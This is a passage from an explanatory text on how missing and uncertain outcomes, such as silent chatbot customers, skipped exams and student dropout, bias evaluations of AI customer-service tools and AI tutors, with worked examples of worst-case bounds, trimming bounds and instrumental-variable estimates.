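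Telephone menus have the same problem, since a caller who hangs up may have heard what she needed or lost patience. According to Intercom's *Understanding Fin outcomes*, the company counts an outcome for Fin's telephone version when a call ends after the caller has asked a question and received at least one answer.

Researchers have studied silence most closely in text chats with human agents. *Silent Abandonment in Text-Based Contact Centers* (Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2025) examines services that let customers describe their problem while they wait in a queue. Some customers give up without closing the app, so an agent later replies to someone who has gone. Others get what they need from the agent's reply and write nothing more. The recorded times and messages show the same pattern in both cases.

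Across 17 companies, between 3% and 70% of conversations fitted this pattern, with an average of 22%. To separate the two kinds of customer, the researchers obtained detailed records from one American telecommunications company. They read a random sample of 650 uncertain conversations and judged that 308 of the customers had abandoned the queue and 342 had received help. They then trained a classifier on these labels, using the words in the chat and details such as the waiting time, and applied it to all the uncertain conversations.

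| Counting rule for uncertain customers | Share of all customers who abandoned |
|---|---|
| All received help | 5.1% |
| The classifier decides | 17.7% |
| Same split as in the hand-read sample | 16.7% |
| All abandoned | 29.5% |

The first row is the company's own figure, which includes only customers who closed the app while waiting. The third and fourth rows are calculated from the paper's counts. The 650 hand-read conversations alone give almost as good an overall estimate as they do with the classifier. The classifier is more useful for deciding what to do about an individual customer. In a test, it correctly flagged 85% of the customers who had left and wrongly flagged 24% of those who had received help.

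The counting rule also led the company to misjudge its own service. The company believed that customers who gave up had waited 7.3 minutes on average, but the average was 15.9 minutes when those who left silently were included. Agents spent about 15% of their capacity on customers who had already left.

Estimates of patience, meaning how long a customer would wait before giving up, vary even more. If an agent replies before a customer gives up, the company learns only that her patience was longer than her wait, so it is right-censored. If she leaves silently, the company learns only that her patience ran out sometime before the agent replied, so it is left-censored.

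The simplest way to estimate average patience is to assume that customers give up at a constant rate, and divide the total time everyone waited by the number who gave up. The average wait was 8.3 minutes, so if only the known 5.1% gave up, average patience is 8.3 ÷ 0.051, or about 163 minutes. If all the uncertain customers gave up too, it is 8.3 ÷ 0.295, or about 28 minutes. Castellanos and colleagues report 166 and 28 minutes for these two rules. With a method that allows for left-censoring, the estimates are further apart, at 188 and 13 minutes.

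The paper's own method gives each uncertain customer a probability of having left, estimates patience from those probabilities, updates the probabilities, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. It estimates patience at 81 minutes, close to the 82 minutes from a sample that includes the hand-read conversations. The agreement is reassuring, although both estimates assume that customers give up at a constant rate, and the labels come from reading chats, not from asking customers.

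### When nearly every chat ends without a verdict

The outcome can also be uncertain for the great majority of customers. Castellanos, Daw and Yom-Tov (2026), in *What You Say Versus When You Say It*, tried to determine which of a food delivery company's 70,662 chats had ended in success. The agents were human, but an AI system suggested replies to them. In 5,145 chats, the customer gave a clear sign of success, such as thanking the agent, and did not come back to complain within an hour. In another 96, the researchers verified that the customer had returned within an hour because the system had cut the chat off. The outcomes of the other 65,421 chats, 93% of the total, were uncertain.

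Counting silence as success would give this company a success rate of 99.9%, and requiring a clear sign of success would give it 7%. Neither rate is believable. The data had no customer identifiers, so the 96 known failures are only those the researchers could match by hand. They estimate that about 19% of the chats closed too early, using a statistical method for data that is only partly labeled.

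Satisfaction surveys don't supply the missing outcomes, because most customers don't answer them. In *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2018), a study of customer service chats, 84% of sessions had no survey response. Among those who responded, 68% gave four or five stars out of five. If every customer had responded, that share could have been anywhere from 11% to 95%.

### Issues resolved per hour

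The best-known study of AI in customer service also depends on what counts as resolved. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents at a company that gradually introduced an AI assistant. The assistant suggested replies, which agents could use or ignore. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Measuring the Productivity Impact of Generative AI*, most of the rollout took place between November 2020 and February 2021, and the researchers also had data on agents who did not receive the tool.

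Agents using the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in speed and quality, while the most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster but their quality fell slightly. The average gain was 13.8% in an earlier version of the paper, and the NBER attributes part of it to agents spending about 9% less time on each chat.

The study's main measure is issues resolved per hour. The abstract doesn't define a resolved issue or mention repeat contact, so the same problem could count as two resolved issues if the customer comes back with it.

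Suppose agents without AI mark 100 issues as resolved and 10 of those customers come back, so the agents really resolved 90. In the same time, agents with AI mark 115. If 10% of their customers also come back, the real gain is still 15%. The gain disappears only if 25 of the 115 (22%) come back. False resolutions therefore distort the comparison little unless AI makes them much more common.

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at the online retailer Alibaba that compared human chat agents who had access to an AI assistant with agents who did not. The assistant diagnosed problems with orders and proposed solutions. The researchers recorded whether each customer returned with the same issue within three days, a measure that doesn't depend on anyone filling in a survey.

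Agents with the assistant worked faster and received higher ratings, but the assistant had no significant effect on repeat contact. This makes a doubling of false resolutions in the earlier study less likely, although that study covered longer and more technical conversations with business customers. Among the fifth of Alibaba's agents with the highest ratings before the trial, however, the assistant lowered ratings and increased repeat contact.

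Ni and colleagues interpret the overall result to mean that service improved but solutions did not. Missing ratings could also contribute to the result, because rating a chat is voluntary. If the assistant made satisfied customers more willing to leave a rating, the average would rise even if nobody was happier.

### Checking on the silent customers

A business that uses Fin could run its own version of Alibaba's check, but it would have to include other channels, because a customer who gets a useless answer may email or telephone the next day. *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution* (Osmundsen, 2026), a forum request to Intercom, suggests measuring the share of customers who open a new conversation within a chosen period. Intercom marked the request as released in June 2026, but a measure based only on Intercom's records would miss customers who telephone.

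In another forum thread, *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (evidueMaker, 2026), contributors discuss how to find false resolutions. One suggests matching Fin's resolutions to email and telephone records by customer, flagging any contact within 72 hours and then within seven days, and reading a sample to separate old problems from new ones. Another, whose business has about 2,000 conversations a month, found only a handful of false resolutions in several audits. In some of these, the customer had come back through another channel. A third recommends checking the refunds Fin promises against payment records, since a customer may thank Fin for a refund that never arrives.

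In Intercom's example, suppose again that 100 of the 250 resolutions are confirmed and 150 are assumed. The business finds that 20 of the 150 silent customers emailed within a week about the same problem. That leaves at most 230 resolutions out of 500, or 46%. The other 130 did not come back, but some may have given up, found the answer elsewhere or switched to a competitor, so the recontact check can't show that the chatbot solved their problems.

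To learn about the 130, the business would have to ask a random sample of them. Suppose it telephones 50 and reaches 40, of whom 28 say Fin solved their problem. Depending on the 10 it couldn't reach, Fin solved the problem for 28 to 38 of the 50, or 56% to 76%. Applying that range to all 130 and adding the 100 confirmed resolutions gives 173 to 199 solved problems. The resolution rate is then 35% to 40% instead of 50%, and the automation rate is 17% to 20% instead of 25%, before allowing for sampling error. Intercom's charge for the month is still $247.50, because none of the 20 customers who emailed reopened their chat, so the business pays $1.24 to $1.43 for each problem Fin solved.

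## An online coding course where most students skipped the exam

When a student skips an exam, nobody knows what she would have scored, just as a company can't tell whether its chatbot helped a customer who stopped replying. But the evaluator does know that she skipped the exam, and the AI tool may be the reason.

Both problems arose in an early experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4 in Code in Place, a free online programming course from Stanford University. *The GPT Surprise* (Nie, Chandak and colleagues, 2024) reports that students with access to GPT-4 scored slightly higher on the exam than students without it, but fewer of them took the exam.

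### Who got GPT-4 and who took the exam

In spring 2023, 8,762 students from 146 countries enrolled in the course. The trial covered the 5,831 who had finished the first week's assignments. Nie and colleagues randomly chose 3,581 of them to receive an offer of GPT-4. At the start of week four, these students got an email about a new chat page on the course website. Before the first chat, the page showed an explanation of the benefits and risks of learning with AI. The 2,250 students in the control group got neither the email nor the page.

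Only 510 of the students offered GPT-4 (14.2%) used it in the nine days before the exam. The optional exam had five programming problems. Students didn't need it for the course certificate, and they received comments on their code but no score. In the group offered GPT-4, 44.1% took the exam, compared with 48.4% of the control group.

For the research, Nie and colleagues converted the comments into a score from 0 to 100. A student who took the exam but left a problem blank lost all the points for that problem, which was 16 points for the second one. A student who skipped the whole exam had no score, so Nie and colleagues still needed a rule for handling skipped exams.

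### Four differences between the same two groups

| What the evaluator compares | Offered group minus control group | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of exam takers | +0.91 points | Did exam takers in the offered group score higher than exam takers in the control group? |
| Average score, with predicted scores for everyone else | +0.67 points | How would the scores differ if everyone had taken the exam and the predictions were right? |
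| Average score, with zero for everyone else | about −3.3 points | How many points did the average student earn, if skipping the exam earns none? |
| Share of students who took the exam | −4.3 percentage points | Did the offer change how many students took the exam? |

The comparison of exam takers is a complete-case analysis. It measures the effect of the offer only if exam takers are a random subset of their group, which Nie and colleagues consider unlikely. Even if they were, the benefit could be negligible, because the comparison's 90% interval runs from 0.00 to 1.89 points.

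The researchers used a model to predict the missing scores from traits recorded before the offer, such as age, country, coding experience and early attendance. This works if the scores are missing at random given those traits. When they tested the model on exam takers it had not been trained on, its typical error was about 19 points, almost as large as the spread of the scores. The recorded traits therefore hardly predict who does well, and the model gives most absent students a score close to the average. As expected, the result, with a 90% interval from −0.37 to 1.72, resembles the one for exam takers alone.

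If missing scores count as zero, the averages are 38.4 in the offered group and 41.7 in the control group. Nie and colleagues reject this rule because students who skipped the exam would almost certainly have scored above zero if they had taken it. The objection is good if the aim is to measure what students know. The rule would make more sense in a course where students had to pass the exam, since skipping it would then mean failing.

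The −3.3 points are also a poor measure of scores. The drop in exam taking accounts for −3.7 points (4.3% of students times the control average of 86.1), and the higher scores of those who took the exam add back only 0.4.

We know whether each student took the exam, so analyzing exam taking requires no rule for missing scores. The evaluator can compare all students by assigned group, and the 95% interval for the difference in exam taking is −6.9 to −1.7 percentage points. This makes the fall in exam taking the best-supported result of the trial, although it doesn't show whether anyone learned less.

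### Worst-case bounds with half the scores missing

The worst-case bounds from the first section show how little the data alone reveal about scores. No score exists for 55.9% of the offered group and 51.6% of the control group. The lowest possible effect gives every absent offered student 0 and every absent control student 100:

38.4 − (41.7 + 51.6) = −54.9 points.

The highest possible effect reverses this:

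(38.4 + 55.9) − 41.7 = +52.6 points.

Exam scores run from 0 to 100, so before the trial an evaluator could say only that the effect on scores was between −100 and +100 points. The trial of 5,831 students roughly halved the width of that range.

If the absent students in the control group would have scored just two points higher on average than those in the offered group, the overall result would shift by about one point, which is more than the published effect. The missing scores could therefore matter even without the implausible extreme in which all absent students would have scored 0 in one group and 100 in the other.

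### Trimming bounds, step by step

Trimming bounds are much narrower because they bound the effect only for people whose outcome the evaluator would observe in either group. Here, these are students who would take the exam with or without the offer. The method comes from Lee. *Generalizing Trimming Bounds for Endogenously Missing Outcome Data Using Random Forests* (Samii, Wang and Zhou, 2025) explains it.

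The method assumes that the offer could change students' decisions to take the exam in only one direction. Suppose it put some students off the exam but never persuaded anyone to take it. Then every exam taker in the offered group would also have taken the exam without the offer. The control group's exam takers include students who would have taken the exam either way and students whom the offer would have put off. The evaluator can't tell them apart, but random assignment lets her work out how many of each to expect.

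The calculation has three steps:

1. Divide the two exam-taking rates: 44.1 ÷ 48.4 = 91.1%. The remaining 8.9% of the control group's 1,089 exam takers, about 97 students, are the surplus.
2. Assume that the surplus students were the best ones, and remove the top 97 scores from the control group. A quarter of the control exam takers scored at least 98.6, so the top 97 averaged between 98.6 and 100. Without them the control average falls from 86.1 to about 84.8. The offered group's average is 87.0, so the upper bound on the effect is about +2.2 points.
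3. Put those scores back, assume that the surplus students were the worst ones, and remove the lowest 97 scores. The control average rises, and subtracting it from 87.0 gives the lower bound.

Nie and colleagues don't report trimming bounds, and calculating an exact lower bound would require the individual scores. But the quartiles and standard deviation they report imply that the lowest 97 control scores averaged between about 25 and 52. Removing those scores would raise the control average to between 89.4 and 92.1, so the lower bound is between −5.1 and −2.4 points.

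The range is now between 5 and 7 points wide, instead of 107. It still includes zero, even before allowing for chance. Whether the effect is positive depends on how the 97 surplus students scored. The published +0.91 was calculated by treating them as average exam takers. If they averaged less than 77, the offer lowered the scores of students who would have taken the exam anyway. That is quite possible, since a student who skips an optional exam because of an email may not have been doing well.

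The bounds also apply only to the 44.1% of students who, under the assumption about direction, would take the exam in either case. The range gives no information about the effect on what the other 55.9% learned.

### Could the offer also attract students to the exam?

The assumption fails if the offer discouraged some students from taking the exam and encouraged others. Nie and colleagues found a hint of this when they grouped countries by the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines health, schooling and living standards. In the countries with the lowest scores, such as Haiti, Nigeria and Afghanistan, 42.3% of students who received the offer took the exam, compared with 27.5% of the control group.

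These percentages are 47 of 111 students and 19 of 69. The difference of 14.8 points has a 95% interval from 0.6 to 29.0 and is no longer statistically significant after correction for the study's 15 tests. The pattern across the other countries makes the difference a little more credible. The share of students who took the exam was lower in the offered group by 1.8 percentage points in countries with a medium score on the index, 5.1 points in those with a high score and 5.9 points in those with a very high score.

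If the increase is real, the offer led about 16 extra students from the poorest countries to take the exam, too few to change the overall bounds much. It would matter more if the same thing happened unseen elsewhere. A net fall of 4.3 percentage points could mean that the offer discouraged 6.3% of students from taking the exam and led another 2% to take it. The evaluator would then have to trim both groups, removing about 4.5% of exam takers from the offered group and 13% from the control group, and the bounds would widen. The exam-taking rates show only the net change, so she can't use them to work out which percentages are right.

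Samii and colleagues offer a partial remedy that lets the direction of the effect on participation vary with people's recorded traits. Here, the evaluator would trim about 35% of exam takers from the offered group in the poorest countries and would trim the control group elsewhere. Samii and colleagues apply the method to an experiment on online conversations between Americans from opposing parties, in which only 469 of 986 participants completed the final survey. More people completed it if they knew their partner's party, but the reanalysis suggests that the effect didn't run in the same direction for the whole sample. The remedy still assumes that people with the same recorded traits all respond in the same direction, but two Nigerian students of the same age and experience could react to the email in opposite ways.

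### The effect on students who used GPT-4

Most students who were offered GPT-4 never used it, so the average effect of the offer could hide a large effect on those who did. Comparing users with non-users would not reveal that effect, because the users were probably keener students to begin with. Among students in the offered group who took the exam, users averaged 88.4 and non-users 86.6. But the users had attended more classes before the offer, and 62.4% of them took the exam, compared with 41.1% of non-users.

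Nie and colleagues instead treat the random offer as an *instrumental variable*, meaning something that changes who uses the tool but affects the outcome in no other way. Because the offer was random, about 14.2% of the control group would also have used GPT-4 if they had received it. Nobody knows which students these are, but the method doesn't need to know. If the offer had no effect on students who ignored it, the whole difference between the two groups must come from the users. So

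effect on users = effect of the offer ÷ share of students who use the tool because of the offer.

For example, if the offer raises the average by 1 point and a tenth of students use the tool, users must have gained 10 points on average. The result describes only people who take up such an offer, so it doesn't show what would happen if the course made everyone use GPT-4.

About 20% of exam takers in the offered group were users, a higher share than in the whole offered group because users took the exam more often. Dividing 0.91 by 0.20 gives an effect on users of about 4.5 points, which matches the published 4.49 (90% interval −0.31 to 9.66). Missing scores complicate both numbers in this division.

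The published effect, which uses predicted scores for everyone else, is 6.86 points, with a 90% interval from 0.30 to 14.13. Dividing the offer's effect of 0.67 points by 14.2% gives 4.7. Nie and colleagues split the data in half and fitted a new prediction model to each half, which may explain some of the gap. The two estimates are compatible because the interval is wide enough to include 4.7. A conventional 95% interval would probably include zero, and the result isn't statistically significant after the correction for multiple tests.

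### Did the email affect students who ignored GPT-4?

The method assumes that the offer affects scores only through use of GPT-4. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that no test can verify this assumption, but consider it reasonable. In support, they compare exam takers in the control group with those who ignored the offer, and find a difference of only 0.54 points, which could easily be due to chance.

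The exam-taking rates cast doubt on the assumption that the email affected only students who went on to use GPT-4. If it did, those 14.2% would account for the whole fall of 4.3 percentage points. Their exam-taking rate would have had to fall by 4.3 ÷ 0.142, or about 30 percentage points, from 92% to 62%. A rate of 92% is hard to believe for an optional exam that fewer than half the class took. More likely, the email discouraged some students who never opened the tool from taking the exam.

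If the email changed which students took the exam, it would bias the estimated effect on users even if it taught nobody anything. Suppose it led weaker non-users to skip the exam, which raised the average score of the remaining non-users by half a point. They make up 80% of the offered group's exam takers, so the group's average would rise by 0.4. The method would attribute this rise to the 20% who used GPT-4, adding 0.4 ÷ 0.20 = 2 points to the estimated effect on them. That is almost half of the published 4.49. If the email mainly led stronger students to skip the exam, the bias would be downward.

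Predicted scores can also make a result look more certain than it is. Among students who took the exam, a direct comparison of GPT-4 users with the control group found a difference of 2.36 points (p = 0.056). After the model filled in the missing scores, the difference was 2.89 points and the p-value fell below 0.001, although no more students had taken the exam.

### What counts as using the tool

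The estimated effect on users also depends on the definition of a user. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the nonprofit Khan Academy, in a two-year school experiment. Nearly all the students (96%) tried it, but most used it lightly. The median student sent it messages on one practice day in three, and in 17% of the exercise sessions that included a mistake.

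If one message makes someone a user, the effect on users of a tool like this is almost the same as the effect of the offer. If an evaluator set a stricter threshold that only a quarter of students met, dividing the effect of the offer by that share would give an estimate four times as large. But this estimate assumes that students below the threshold gained nothing, although some of them did use the tutor.

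*LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It* (2025) took a different approach with people training to be tutors, who could request AI feedback on their answers. It compared those who received the feedback with people in the control group who seemed likely to have requested it. This comparison avoids assuming that an offer has no effect on people who ignore it, but it assumes that the recorded traits capture every difference between people who ask for feedback and people who don't.

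An evaluator can also strengthen the instrument by encouraging use. In *Guidance Over Adoption*, Gallegos randomly encouraged econometrics students at a Chilean university to try a course-specific AI assistant before their midterm exam, and the encouragement raised reported use. When an offer or nudge changes more people's behaviour, the evaluator divides the group average by a larger share, so any bias in that average grows less.

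### Why fewer students took the exam

Students in the offered group also did less homework. The two groups had completed it at similar rates before the offer, but in week six 45.2% of the offered group completed it, compared with 49.8% of the control group. The fall in exam taking is therefore unlikely to be due to something about the exam itself. The fall surprised Nie and colleagues, because every earlier experiment that advertised a new feature this way in the course had increased participation.

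They suggest several explanations, one being that the email may have reminded students that AI can write code, and so made programming jobs look less secure. Almost half the class had given a job as a reason for enrolling, and the fall was largest among students aged 23 to 40 and those with a moderate amount of coding experience. However, among students who received the offer, 43.4% of those who wanted a programming job took the exam, against 44.7% of the others. That comparison has no control group, so it is weak evidence either way.

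Distrust of AI is another possibility. In a survey across 31 countries at about the time of the course, trust in AI was generally higher in emerging economies, which fits the pattern by country. Some students may have disliked a chatbot in a course built around human teachers, or felt discouraged that a machine could easily do what they found hard. The introductory text may also have put people off, although emphasising the benefits rather than the risks made no difference.

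If the last explanation is right, the trial counted some successful learners as dropouts. These students would have discovered through the email that they could learn faster from ChatGPT, and left because they no longer needed the course. Only about 2% of students in a survey said they had used ChatGPT outside the course, but those who had left for ChatGPT were probably among the least likely to respond.

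The data don't distinguish between these explanations. Double sampling would have helped, for instance by paying a random sample of the absent students to take the exam and asking them why they had stopped.

### Dropout in later experiments

Another experiment, in a course with the same enrolment of 8,762 students from 146 countries, used AI within the programming task. According to *A Large Scale RCT on Effective Error Messages in CS1*, students who received error messages written by GPT repeated the error 23.1% less often on their next attempt than students who received standard messages. An outcome measured minutes later is less vulnerable to dropout than an exam at the end of the following week, but it is still missing for students who give up after seeing the message.

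Some of the same researchers made dropout the main outcome in a trial of human help. In *TeachNow*, Malik, Woodrow and colleagues (2024) describe a system that let volunteer teachers offer a live session to students working on an assignment. They report that a single session raised retention by almost 15%. Retention has no missing values because the course website recorded who was still active.

Students had to accept the offer of help, and only 375 of the 1,056 who received one had a session. The researchers compared those who had a session with similar students whom a lottery had excluded from offers, some of whom would have declined. Malik and colleagues note that people who accept help may be more excited about the course and so less likely to quit anyway. Comparing everyone eligible for offers with everyone the lottery excluded would have avoided this problem, though the average effect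 would have been smaller and harder to detect.

*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports a trial of an AI science tutor called Medly with 929 pupils preparing for GCSEs, the exams English pupils take at about 16. Of these pupils, 644 took the final test, while 33.2% of the control group and 27.7% of the AI group did not. Pupils with Medly scored 2.56 marks higher, with a 95% interval from 1.39 to 3.73. The paper calls this an intention-to-treat effect, although it covers only pupils who took the final test.

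Trimming bounds now require removing the surplus test takers from the AI group, about 25 pupils, or 7.6% of its 332. The published effect size implies a standard deviation of about 7.8 marks. If the scores were roughly bell-shaped, removing the top 25 would lower the AI group's average by about 1.2 marks, and removing the bottom 25 would raise it by the same amount. The effect on pupils who would take the test in either case would then lie between about 1.4 and 3.8 marks. Unlike the Code in Place result, this effect stays positive after trimming, though the range ignores sampling error. The bounds also assume that Medly never caused a pupil to miss the test.

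Students had a stronger reason to finish the course in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, by Chung, Zhang and colleagues. The five-month Python course in Taipei ended with an in-person exam for a government-endorsed certificate that students could use in college applications. All the students had an AI tutor, but for one of the two groups an algorithm also chose practice problems to suit each student. That group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on the exam.

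The analysis covers only 770 of the 1,047 students who joined. It excludes students who dropped out, students flagged for cheating, and some whose programme wasn't comparable. Chung and colleagues set the main exclusion criteria in advance and found no significant difference in attrition between the groups. Different kinds of students could still have left each group, for instance, if the algorithm kept some engaged while tiring others. The Hechinger Report adds that the students had volunteered for the course and many were highly motivated, so dropout could be higher in an ordinary class.

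Universities can avoid much of this loss by using exams that students have to take anyway. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) randomly assigned students in a course on mathematical proof to early or late access to an AI system, and had grade and usage records for 153 of the 155 who agreed to take part. One student had no score for the second midterm because they had withdrawn from the course. Data collection stopped before the final exam for lack of money, which limits the comparison to the midterms but does not bias it, because both groups were affected equally.

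Compulsory exams also show whether better homework reflects learning. In *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (2026), also about a proof course, early access to an AI tutor raised homework scores by 2.71 points. The benefit didn't carry over to exams, so homework scores alone would have made the tutor look successful.

Missing scores can again become a problem, on a larger scale, when a trial assigns whole courses, because one instructor who withdraws can remove a whole class's scores from the data. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) used this design, assigning 26 courses to use AI and 21 to a control group, with 7,200 enrolments over three terms.

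## Scoring only the pupils who finished or used the software enough

About half the students in Code in Place skipped the exam. A trial of AI chatbots in Belgian schools lost three quarters of its test scores, and the researchers filled the gaps by assuming pupils without scores had learned nothing. Makers of tutoring software often report results only for pupils who used it for the recommended number of minutes a week.

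### A tax lesson that most pupils didn't finish

In *The Double-Edged Sword of AI*, Polanco-Jiménez and De Witte (2025) tested online lessons on Belgian income tax with 2,440 pupils from 58 Flemish secondary schools. They randomly assigned the pupils within each class to three groups. The control group used ordinary course materials. The second group had shorter lessons and a generic chatbot that covered the principles of taxation but not the Belgian tax code. The third had a chatbot that was tailored to the curriculum and the tax code and adapted to each pupil's answers. Pupils took tests before the lesson, straight afterwards and two months later.

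Only 617 pupils (25.3%) gave complete data for the second test. According to the August 2025 draft, completion was 19.3% in the control group, 23.8% with the generic chatbot and 33.5% with the tailored one.

The draft's main finding is that the generic chatbot cut completion by 5.0 percentage points compared with the control group, but by these rates, completion was higher with the generic chatbot. The draft also reports that the tailored chatbot raised completion by 9.7 points over the control group, but 9.7 points is the gap between the two chatbots.

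The text has probably swapped the control and generic rates. One table gives the control rate as 23.8%, and swapping the rates back makes the finishers add up to 616, the number of pupils in the draft's analysis of second-test scores. But another table lists 736 finishers, and a third implies 767. It is therefore unclear how the generic chatbot affected completion, though the tailored group finished most often in every version of the figures.

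The table with 736 finishers shows how they had scored before the lesson, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Group | Earlier score of finishers | Earlier score of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.371 | 0.318 |
| Generic chatbot | 0.385 | 0.306 |
| Tailored chatbot | 0.354 | 0.322 |

In all three groups, the pupils who finished had higher earlier scores than those who dropped out. They had also been more self-confident in the generic chatbot group and keener on AI in the tailored chatbot group. Polanco-Jiménez and De Witte conclude that the tailored chatbot kept a broader range of pupils engaged. The gap in earlier scores was smallest in that group, but the difference from the control group's gap could easily be due to chance.

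### Counting a missing gain as zero

Polanco-Jiménez and De Witte estimate the effect on everyone assigned by setting the learning gain of every missing pupil to zero. They call the result a conservative lower bound, reasoning that an unfinished lesson is unlikely to make anyone know less.

Counting missing pupils' gains as zero can make a chatbot appear to help when it taught nobody anything extra. Suppose everyone in two groups of 100 does the lesson and gains 10 points, but only 30 pupils in the chatbot group and 20 in the control group take the test afterwards. If the rest are counted as gaining zero, the average gain is 3 points with the chatbot and 2 without it. If the missing pupils had never opened the lesson, the zeros would be right and the extra point would be real.

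The draft's checks also show that zero isn't the most cautious value to assign to missing pupils. The tailored chatbot's effect on immediate learning is 0.035 standard deviations with zeros, but only 0.008 if every missing pupil is given the median finisher's gain. For the case where they are all given the highest gain, the text reports a negative effect, but the table gives a positive one, 0.060.

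The draft also gives two figures for the full-sample effect, 0.06 standard deviations in the abstract and 0.036 in the main text. It reports 0.06 as the effect for pupils who finished only because they had the tailored chatbot, so the abstract may have used the wrong estimate.

All these checks give missing pupils the same value in every group. Worst-case bounds would be far wider. For a yes/no outcome, such as whether a pupil can work out a tax bill, the bounds on the tailored chatbot's effect would span 143 or 147 of a possible 200 percentage points, depending on which completion rate belongs to the control group.

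The draft presents trimming bounds of 0.01 to 0.11 standard deviations as strong evidence of a benefit because both ends are above zero. The bounds are surprisingly narrow, given that the method would have to remove at least 29% of the tailored group's finishers. If gains were roughly bell-shaped, removing the top 29% would lower the average by nearly half a standard deviation, and removing the bottom 29% would raise it by as much. The resulting range would be about ten times as wide as the reported one.

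### The result after two months

Only 141 pupils took the third test. The draft reports that among pupils who finished because of the tailored chatbot, knowledge after two months was 0.36 standard deviations higher.

This estimate uses assignment as an instrumental variable, a method that should include everyone assigned, even those who didn't finish. But the analysis covers only the 141 pupils with a score, all of whom had finished their lesson. In this sample, being assigned the tailored chatbot is the same as finishing its lesson, so the method has no selection to correct. A simple comparison of the same 141 pupils gives 0.39, which Polanco-Jiménez and De Witte present as an example of severe selection bias. Their estimate for all 2,440 pupils is −0.026, with a standard error of 0.264, so it is compatible with a large benefit or a large harm.

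In November 2025 the researchers updated the trial's public registration with an abstract that has different results for the same number of pupils. *The Tailoring Premium* (De Witte and Polanco-Jimenez, 2025) now reports that the tailored chatbot raised immediate learning by 0.126 standard deviations and completion by 13.2 percentage points. The two-month effect on pupils induced to finish is now 0.309. Learning with the generic chatbot is statistically indistinguishable from learning with ordinary materials. The registration gives no reason for the changes and lists no public data, so outsiders can't check which figures are right.

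The registration also includes a sample-size calculation, which set a target of 732 pupils per group. The researchers recruited between 771 and 870 per group, but collected fewer than 732 second-test scores from all three groups combined.

### How economists test for attrition bias

*Testing Attrition Bias in Field Experiments* (Ghanem, Hirshleifer and Ortiz-Becerra, 2019) reviewed 96 experiments from economics journals. In 79% of them, the researchers tested whether dropout rates differed between groups. In 61%, they compared the groups' baseline traits among people who stayed, among people who left, or both. The average dropout rate was 15%, far below the Belgian trial's 75%.

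Comparing dropout rates is the most common test for bias, but equal rates can hide it, as the first section showed. Pupils' scores from before the trial can sometimes reveal it. Suppose two groups each have 50 strong pupils, who scored 70 before the trial, and 50 weaker ones, who scored 50. In the group using an AI tutor, 20 of the weaker pupils drop out because they dislike it. In the group taking ordinary lessons, 20 of the strong pupils drop out because they are bored. Both groups lose 20% of their pupils, but the earlier scores of those who remain average 62.5 in the AI group and 57.5 in the other.

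| | AI tutor | Ordinary lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout rate | 20% | 20% |
| Average earlier score of those who stayed | 62.5 | 57.5 |
| Average earlier score of those who left | 50 | 70 |

The dropout rates are equal, but the pupils who stayed with the AI tutor were already 5 points ahead before it taught them anything. This is possible because the tutor in the example keeps some pupils who would otherwise have left and drives away others who would have stayed. If it could have only one of these effects, equal dropout rates would mean that the same kinds of pupils remained in both groups.

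Dropout rates can also differ between groups even when the estimate is valid. Ghanem and colleagues reanalysed four published experiments with high dropout, and their results suggested that, for about a third of the outcomes, comparing dropout rates would reject valid estimates too often.

They recommend comparing people's earlier scores on the outcome. To estimate the effect only on people who stayed, the stayers in the two groups should have had similar scores beforehand, and the leavers in one group should have had similar scores to the leavers in the other. To extend the result to everyone in the study, the stayers and leavers in both groups should all have had similar scores.

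The Belgian averages allow a rough version of both tests. Before the lesson, finishers scored 0.354 in the tailored group and 0.371 in the control group, while non-finishers scored 0.322 and 0.318. Chance could easily produce either difference between the groups, so the first test shows no problem with comparing finishers, even though completion rates differed. The second test fails because the control group's finishers had clearly outscored its non-finishers (p = 0.008). A result for finishers therefore can't be assumed to hold for the other three quarters of the pupils.

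Passing the first test isn't proof either, because pupils may leave for reasons that their earlier scores don't reflect.

### Pupils who reach the recommended minutes

Minimum-use rules create a similar problem even when every pupil has a test score. Khan Academy recommends at least 30 minutes of maths practice a week on its platform. Education Next's *The Practice Problem* describes a 2022 Khan Academy study of 99 US school districts, in which pupils who used the platform as recommended gained 0.26 standard deviations. Only 4.7% of pupils used it that way.

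*The solution for the 'other 95 percent' to learn math* (Horn, 2024) summarises studies of other products with similar results. Among pupils who met the recommended minimum, roughly 5% in each study, the gains were 0.20 standard deviations for DreamBox, 0.22 for i-Ready and 0.14 for IXL. If the 4.7% in the Khan Academy study gained 0.26 because of the software and nobody else gained anything, the average gain across all pupils would be 0.012 standard deviations.

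The gain among heavy users may not be due to the software at all. Suppose 5 pupils in every 100 are very keen and improve by 10 points a year whatever they use, while the other 95 improve by 2. Only the keen pupils reach 30 minutes a week on a platform that teaches nothing. They improve by 10 points, compared with an average of 2.4 in a similar class without the platform, so the platform appears to add 7.6 points. Random assignment wouldn't fix this, because the evaluator would still be comparing the keenest pupils in one group with everyone in the other.

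Better-controlled estimates are smaller. Oreopoulos and Low cite research that compared classrooms using Khan Academy for different amounts of time and found a gain of 0.0047 standard deviations per hour of practice in a year. Thirty minutes a week for 36 weeks is 18 hours, which gives a gain of about 0.085, a third of the 0.26 among pupils who used it as recommended.

Khan Academy replies to the charge that its software helps only 5% of pupils by saying that pupils benefit from every extra minute, not only from reaching the minimum. In an interview with Stanford University (2026), a researcher had expected pupils to need a minimum amount of practice before they benefited at all, and was surprised to find that the benefit rose linearly with practice. Average use was about six hours a year. This is a good answer to the charge, but it also weakens the case for a minimum-use rule, because if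 ten minutes a week does some good, there's no reason to leave out pupils who do ten minutes.

Usage can also improve. Khan Academy (2025) reports that in Newark, New Jersey, where schools built the platform into maths lessons, the share of pupils who met the usage recommendation rose from roughly 50% to over 70% in a year.

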